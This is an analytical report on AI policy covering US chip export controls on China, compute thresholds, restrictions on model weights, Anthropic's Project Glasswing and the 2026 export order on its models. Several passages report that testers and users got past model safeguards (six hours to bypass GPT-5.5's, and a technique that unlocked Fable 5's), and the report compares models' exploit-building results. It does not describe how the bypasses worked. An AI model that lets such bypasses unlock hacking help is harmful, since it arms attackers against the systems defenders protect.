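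Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to select only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This fits the performance effect, because if the companies that spend most usually discover new dangers first, watching them gives regulators an early warning, even though smaller developers will later reach the same capabilities below the threshold. But some dangers may come from models that were always below the threshold. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 operations, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

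The approach also depends on large training runs continuing to produce the newest capabilities. Erben and colleagues believed in 2025 that training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, but acknowledged that the measurements were very uncertain. Their belief is consistent with efficiency tripling each year, but not with it growing 16-fold or 60-fold. They also warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers could keep improving an old base model with little additional compute. They saw no sign of this at the time, but Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has since improved on GLM-5.2 without a new base model. GLM-5.3 was catching up with a closed model rather than introducing a new capability, so it does not refute the case for watching the largest runs. But it does mean that regulators also need another way to find out when a dangerous capability has spread.

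## Have the controls on AI chips held?

Governments use compute thresholds to decide which models to examine, and chip controls to limit how much compute a rival can get. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly rewritten its rules. Chinese developers have still gained access to advanced chips by buying redesigned versions, renting chips abroad and using smuggled ones. The controls have probably limited how many chips those developers can use, but it is uncertain by how much.

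### Redesigned chips, 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that exceeded both a limit on processing speed and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. The second limit mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep sharing results. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same processing speed but slower links. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in 2023. Nvidia could sell both to China without a licence.

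Officials took a year to respond. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* describes the next rule, of October 2023, as an attempt to stop companies from designing products that fall just below the limits. The rule dropped the test of link speed and added one of performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Performance density is a chip's processing performance divided by its area. Without such a test, a buyer could combine several small unrestricted chips to match the power of one restricted chip, much as buyers in the 1990s had built clusters from permitted computers.

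The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers from shipping chips onwards to China. It covered companies based in China too, wherever they operated. Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. But the H20 can fetch data from memory faster than the H100, which helps when a company runs a finished model for its users. The new limit therefore restricted training models much more than running them.

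In December 2024, the US government restricted more of the equipment China needs to make its own chips. It also restricted, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

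### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the broadest of the chip controls. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, sorted countries into tiers and limited how much computing power most of them could import. It also covered the weights of some closed models. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that a customer could still receive about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence (26.9 million TPP, or total processing performance).

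Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which made it easier for most of the world to buy American chips, although the older restrictions on China stayed in force. The day after the announcement, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of American rules, so anyone using them risked penalties. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) notes that the warning also covered companies outside the United States.

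Policy on sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale there. In August it agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from it in China. According to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*, China's internet regulator then told firms including Alibaba and ByteDance not to buy another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had no plans to ship anything to China, according to Space Daily's *Nvidia shares fall as CEO dashes hopes for China chip sales* (2025).

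A month later, President Trump allowed sales of the H200, for a 25% fee. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance but is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained barred. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. Officials would review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. AMD's MI325X, rated at 20,919, fell just under the limit. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers. Chinese companies' data centres outside China still faced a presumption of refusal, so a Chinese firm could have a better chance of getting an H200 for use in China than abroad.

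Licensing records that a congressional committee released on 19 November 2026 show that companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the government approved 879,000, about a quarter. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies.

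Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). About ten companies had permission to buy the H200 by May, but none had received any. In July, a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. The 879,000 approved chips are almost nine times as many as xAI's Memphis cluster had when it opened.

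### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one abroad, because BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Companies in Singapore or Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips without a licence, install them in a local data centre and rent them to a customer in Beijing. This route stayed open from the first chip rule in October 2022 until November 2026.

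Chinese companies rented many chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of the American cloud providers Oracle and Google. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips rented abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, as CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports.

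The rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, remote access to more than 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 758 H100s exceed the limit. The table gives the equivalent for other chips, from National Law Review's figures.

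| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This limit is low for a data centre, but it still allows a developer a useful amount of computing. At 40% of their peak speed, 757 H100s would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about a year, and could match the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2 in a little over five months. A company with more money could rent just under the limit from each of several data centres. The rule combines sites that operate as a single pool, so the company could not easily train one model across them, but it could run separate experiments at each.

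The rule leaves some access uncontrolled. Its text does not cover chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported. It also exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) predicts that this exemption will benefit some social media and shopping companies. Data centres above the limit can apply for a licence, which officials will consider case by case. Those already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain one, so the rule's full effect was still unknown in December 2026.

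The same rule requires a licence for nearly all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. It also tightens the conditions under which foreign factories may make advanced chips for Chinese designers.

BIS now claims that renting was never entirely uncontrolled. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS reads this phrase as covering a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and that it has invited companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. But BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. According to WilmerHale, that support suggests BIS doubted its existing authority, and the bill has not become law. If BIS's new reading is right,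 officials left some renting unchecked for three years by not enforcing their own rule.

The rule came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia during a controversy over his links to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden administration, said the controversy drove the decision to issue the rule, according to Voice of America's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Nvidia's board brought Huang back as chief executive on 23 November.

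### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. There is no comparably careful public estimate for 2026.

Newer evidence shows that smuggling is substantial, but not how much there is in total. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents, including purchase notices and building contracts, and found over $3 billion of projects that depend on restricted Nvidia chips. Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*, which reports the review, notes that the sum includes construction and power as well as chips. Some of the projects were only plans, and a purchase notice does not prove that the chips arrived. In March 2026, American prosecutors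 charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, in a smuggling case. Huang had long said that there was no evidence of smuggling.

The Megaspeed case shows why outsiders struggle to tell smuggling from renting. The company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, and rented much of it to Alibaba. BIS's advice at the time suggested that the rental was legal if the chips stayed in South-East Asia, but moving them to China would have been smuggling. Trade records would show the equipment entering Malaysia in either case.

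The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List of companies that need a licence to buy American technology. In its filing, the department cited a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diverting chips, but did not claim to have proved that they had (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). One of the seven belongs to Alibaba, which calls the listing erroneous.

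The listing's effect is also disputed. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but most are made in Taiwan. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing will hardly affect Megaspeed because the listing lacks a designation that extends American control to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that Megaspeed's license applications now face a presumption of refusal. If so, McGuire's objection applies mainly to weaker chips.

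Inspectors could find diverted chips more easily if the chips reported their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require features that do this. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes the bill because, it argues, the mechanisms are untested and could reduce trust in American chips. The association's members have a stake in this, since they would have to build the mechanisms and might lose sales, but the concern about trust is reasonable because Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips before.

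### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei makes the best-known Chinese alternative. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum. Kessler was defending the controls, and Huawei had reason to impress customers and its suppliers' investors, so the true number may lie between the two.

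The 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's processing speed. If Huawei met its target, the year's output would have the computing power of about 480,000 H100s, just over half that of the 879,000 foreign chips that Washington approved in six months. Other Chinese firms add to the total. Alibaba presented its Zhenwu V900 in September 2026 as the most powerful AI chip in China, but the chip's speed is weak evidence of how many a factory can produce.

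Manufacturing equipment is one limit on that output. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses an older type of machine and exposes each layer several times, which takes longer and produces more faulty chips. Huawei got round this limit for a time by having processors made abroad. Researchers at CSIS estimated in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million processors for Huawei's Ascend chips, ordered through other companies. Some of the chips counted as Chinese in 2024 and 2025 therefore contained Taiwanese parts, and output in those years overstates what Chinese factories could make alone.

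Memory is the other limit. Without high-bandwidth memory, an AI chip sits idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the world's supply. Chinese companies stockpiled this memory before the December 2024 export rule and have been developing their own. Huawei announced in 2025 that its next chips would use memory it had developed itself. If that memory works and factories can make enough of it, the 2024 rule will lose much of its effect. The rule may still have been worthwhile, because even two years of shortage would have reduced China's output of AI chips while AI was advancing quickly.

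### How scarce is computing power in China?

Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of chips both before and after the rule on renting. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company could train its next models. Alibaba said only that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a late product, but Tencent's admission could also hurt its share price.

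Alibaba's spending supports Liang's point about money. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $7.6 billion, up 60% from a year earlier. A company spending that much could buy far more foreign chips if it were allowed to.

The best public comparison of American and Chinese capacity uses data from March 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese companies had become more secretive about their machines. The figures also count chips by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that Alibaba rents would not appear as Chinese.

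Sales figures from 2026 also suggest, though less precisely, that Chinese developers are getting far fewer Nvidia chips than their American rivals. Customers based in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July, about 8% of the total, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That figure covers everything Nvidia sells and excludes chips that a company like Megaspeed bought and rented to Chinese users, but the gap would still be large if the true share were twice as high.

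As a rough calculation, suppose rented chips provide a third of China's AI computing and the new rule removes all of them, while the rest keeps growing as before. China would have to increase what remains by half to return to its earlier total. That would take about seven months if its capacity doubled every year, and about three and a half months if it quadrupled. The actual delay would be shorter if data centres obtained licences or Chinese companies moved their work to the United States.

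### What DeepSeek's R1 did and did not show

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

Much of the surprise came from the reported $5.6 million cost of training V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 states that the main training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The company multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure is therefore an estimate for one successful run, and a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent to become capable of it.

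The H800s matter most for judging the controls, because Nvidia designed them to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell them legally until the 2023 rule took effect. Their slow links caused difficulty, and DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip to manage traffic between machines. R1 is strong evidence against the 2022 limit on links, because it shows that good engineers could work around it. But officials had abandoned that limit 15 months before R1 appeared.

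R1 was a weaker test of the 2023 rule. Chips last for years, so a company that can't buy new ones falls behind its rivals in computing power only gradually. DeepSeek also needed many more chips to serve a popular model than to train it. In February 2025 it temporarily stopped customers from adding credit because it was short of servers.

R1 showed that a developer with about 2,000 chips could get closer to the leading models than most people had thought, which weakens any claim that a moderate chip shortage will keep a rival far behind. More chips might still have helped DeepSeek. The company published its methods, so American developers with many more chips could use them too.

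### Delay or substitution

Supporters of the controls can make a strong case even if some chips get through. Smugglers must pay middlemen, buyers of smuggled chips get no support from the maker, and companies that rent chips abroad depend on providers that the US government can pressure. All of this makes computing more expensive. With less computing power, researchers can try fewer ideas and companies can serve fewer users. On this view, it does not matter that Chinese developers have some H100s, as long as American developers have newer chips and several times as many. Keeping a rival a generation behind was also the more realistic aim of Cold War controls.

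Opponents argue that the controls create the rival industry they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to use Huawei's, whose software is less familiar to programmers. Once it can no longer rely on American supplies, it spends the money to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei gains customers, revenue and experience. Lau expects all Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the longer run and says the industry is "progressing very fast." American firms also lose sales that would have helped to pay for their next products. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero in 2025.

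The cost to Nvidia has been bearable so far. The company was still worth about $4 trillion in November 2026, and it can sell chips to other countries instead of China. Losing sales to China would matter more if demand in those countries fell, or if Huawei began to compete for customers there.

The requests to ship 3.4 million foreign chips in six months suggest that domestic supply fell far short of Chinese demand. Buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected to receive only part of their order, but even the 879,000 approved chips exceeded Huawei's planned output of the 910C for all of 2026. This favours the supporters for now. However, Beijing told companies not to buy a permitted Nvidia chip in 2025, even though Chinese factories could not meet demand. That suggests the Chinese government will pursue self-sufficiency whether or not Washington loosens its rules,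 so lifting the controls now might not win back the market.

It is harder to tell how the controls affected model quality. In the summer of 2026, after almost four years of controls, open-weight models, mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by a few months. If chips were as decisive as supporters of the controls believe, the lag should have grown. But Chinese developers could rent the restricted chips throughout that period, and they might have trailed by even less without the controls.

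The end of that access will be a better test. If the new rule removes a large part of China's computing power after February 2027, and Chinese developers' new models arrive later or fall further behind on private tests within a year or so, the supporters will have much stronger evidence. If rented capacity falls but the lag stays the same, either chips matter less than the supporters believe or other supplies have filled the gap. Prices could help show which explanation is right. A high and rising price for an hour of computing in China, compared with Singapore or the United States, would mean chips were still scarce and developers were managing with fewer.

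The case for substitution needs different evidence from factories. The number of working AI chips that Chinese plants make with Chinese memory and equipment matters more than the speed of the best chip. If that number rises several times faster than it did before the controls, and the acceleration is greatest in the products that Washington restricted, opponents will have a good argument that the controls sped up production. Sales of Chinese chips to data centres in countries that are free to buy Nvidia's would be stronger evidence still, because those customers would be choosing them for reasons other than American export law.

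## What happened when access to the strongest AI models was restricted?

Chip controls take effect before a model exists, but developers and governments have also restricted finished models. In an early case, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in the same style, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights. It then released bigger versions in stages. In August, two graduates of Brown University published a model they had trained that was the same size as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

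### The licence rule for model weights

The US government tried to restrict model weights by law in January 2025. Its rule required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if training had used 10^26 or more operations, and officials would normally refuse applications except for countries they considered low-risk. According to Mondaq, the rule also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on equipment subject to American export law. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

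The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models built from them if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, but this exemption had almost no effect because the rule measured power in training operations. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each used less than half the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a closed model that used fewer than either of them was already below the threshold.

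The exemption also did not account for how capable open models had become. Under the rule, xAI would probably still have needed a licence to send Grok 4's weights abroad after DeepSeek published V3.2, an open model that scored almost as well.

BIS did not believe any model had reached the threshold when it issued the rule, and it gave up enforcement before companies had to comply, so the rule never kept any weights from anyone. When BIS removed the control on weights in November 2026, it also removed the clause on foreign-made ones, according to Holland & Knight. Even if enforced, the rule would have changed little for developers who kept their weights to themselves, unless they wanted to run a model in a foreign data centre. It did not cover foreign customers who only sent questions to a model and received answers.

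### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic expected the same ability to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use it safely, and wanted the organisations that maintain important software to find and repair their flaws first.

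The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

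On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. People now had to check, report and repair these flaws, which took longer than finding them. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme included only about 200 organisations, so it kept the model from most defenders as well as from attackers.

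The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that some critics dismissed the restriction as publicity. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve more customers. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that officials gave limited computing power as one important reason when the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout. The size of the group given access is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thought the model was.

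### Finding flaws and building attacks

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills, and Mythos Preview's lead was much clearer at building exploits.

The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. At 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for much more searching than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, one of the world's most heavily checked code libraries, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of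 the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw in a short piece of code may be easier than finding it in a whole program.

XBOW, a firm that tests security by attacking systems, found a clearer advantage for Mythos Preview, which missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. In one comparison, Mythos Preview's success rate at finding a flaw was about 92%, and GPT-5.5's was about 88% (odds of about 11 to 1 and 7.5 to 1). XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost.

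The open-weight model GLM-5.2 also did well at finding one kind of flaw. The security firm Semgrep asked several models to look for places where an application fails to check whether a user may see a requested item. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, and the best of three Claude models scored 37%. Semgrep warned that this was one run on one set of data. When Semgrep's own software guided them to the relevant parts of the code, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53%. In the summer of 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said in SC Media that Mythos Preview's real achievement was generating exploits, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that."

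The results for building attacks support him. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 out of 16 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.5, according to gentic.news. A run with Mythos Preview cost $36,428, about 12 times as much as one with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is uncertain, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

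### How long Anthropic's lead lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and at first it seemed to have ended Anthropic's lead. On AISI's hardest isolated tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That 2.8-point difference means little, because Mythos Preview's own score varied by more. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had earlier given it 73% on expert tasks.

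On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and an early version of Mythos Preview in three. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version, which Glasswing partners also received. It completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 this time completed it in three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Neither simulation had active defenders or penalized setting off alarms, so a well-guarded network would be harder to attack.

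GPT-5.6 Sol closed most of the gap with Mythos in building exploits. OpenAI called it "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench, with only about a third of the output. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* gives OpenAI's scores as 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for the newer Mythos 5. These figures put GPT-5.6 Sol just below Mythos Preview, although SC Media reported that GPT-5.6 had surpassed it on this test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, also judged it "still short of Mythos". Vetted partners got GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced its general release on 9 July.

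The table compares Mythos Preview with these rivals and two Chinese open-weight models. Testers scored ExploitBench in different ways, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Rival | Test | Rival's result | Mythos Preview's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Hardest isolated tasks | 71.4% | 68.6% (early version) | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | AISI |
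| GPT-5.5 | ExploitBench, average out of 16 | 5.5 | 9.9 | gentic.news |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | ExploitBench, OpenAI's figures | 73.5% | 74.2% | Penligent |
| Kimi K3 (July, open-weight) | "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI; AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August, open-weight) | ExploitBench, complete attacks in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 | Kumari |

Anthropic's lead therefore lasted a few weeks at most on isolated tasks. In building Chrome exploits, its lead over closed rivals lasted 93 days, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 129 days after the Mythos Preview announcement and published the weights about two weeks later. The lead over open-weight models was probably longer for attacks on whole networks, given Kimi K3's result and GLM-5.3's weak performance in Irregular's longer scenarios. These figures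 exclude the weeks when Anthropic and its partners were already using the model privately.

Other developers caught up sooner than Anthropic had forecast. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had one within five weeks, according to its own ExploitBench figures, and Z.ai came close on the same test in under three months. Two companies are fewer than Anthropic's forecast of "many", but an attacker needs a model from only one of them.

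OpenAI's release did not immediately give attackers the same ability, because OpenAI also restricted access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the GPT-5.6 family "High" for cybersecurity risk, and the company kept GPT-5.6's strongest security functions for vetted members of its Daybreak programme. Anthropic's restriction thus remained useful after its lead had ended, but it depended on other developers restricting access too, much as CoCom depended on every major producer refusing to sell. Z.ai did not do so, and published GLM-5.3's weights about 20 weeks after the Mythos announcement. Anyone with enough chips could then run a model that came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

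Some attackers may not have had to wait that long. AISI's testers took six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it worked on every malicious hacking request they tried from OpenAI's list. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

### The export order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was public and had safeguards against uses such as hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some of those safeguards lifted. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US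 Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American export control on a particular frontier model.

The June order barred foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. That was stricter than the usual treatment of deemed exports, which lets foreigners in the United States operate controlled equipment.

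The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone, which removed Fable 5 from a service with hundreds of millions of users, but kept its older models available. Business customers could not easily have separated their users by nationality either. Greenberg Traurig points out that requests also reach a model through programming tools, sales software and automated agents, so a company would have to trace who was behind each one.

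The letter did not explain the security concern, and accounts of the cause differ. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies warned the Commerce Department that users could bypass the safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames Anthropic's response to the problem and says its unwillingness to address the concerns damaged trust.

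Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the reported technique exposed a few simple flaws that were already known. Anthropic (2026) later reported that at least eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the demonstrated behaviour was already available from a Chinese supplier, and blocking it in Fable 5 did not keep it from anyone. Officials may have been more worried that a similar weakness would let users reach the exploit-building skills that other models lacked. Anthropic said that no tester had found a way to unlock those skills broadly, but that somebody probably would in the future. The government had given the company its evidence only verbally, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the risk was.

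The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Some of the order's severity may therefore have come from the company's dispute with the government rather than the technical risk.

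The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its promises.

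Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to The Free Press Journal. Blocked requests went to an older model. The company promised to let federal testers examine future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses.

### A fast and blunt control

The Commerce Department's order worked within hours, while the United States took more than eight years to bring the 2013 agreement on hacking software into force. Officials could act quickly in June because the order concerned two products from one American company, which ran them on computers it controlled. They could not have withdrawn GLM-5.3 in the same way once its weights were public.

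At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the public launch, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." OpenAI released the model to the public about two weeks later. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show their models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Less than two weeks after he signed it, his administration issued a compulsory order against Anthropic.

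The speed of the ban harmed people whom the government had no reason to restrict. American users lost access to both models because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Federal agencies were among the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, so the government had cut off some of its own defenders for two weeks. A developer could have complied by cutting off only foreign users if it had built a system to verify customers' nationality before receiving an order.

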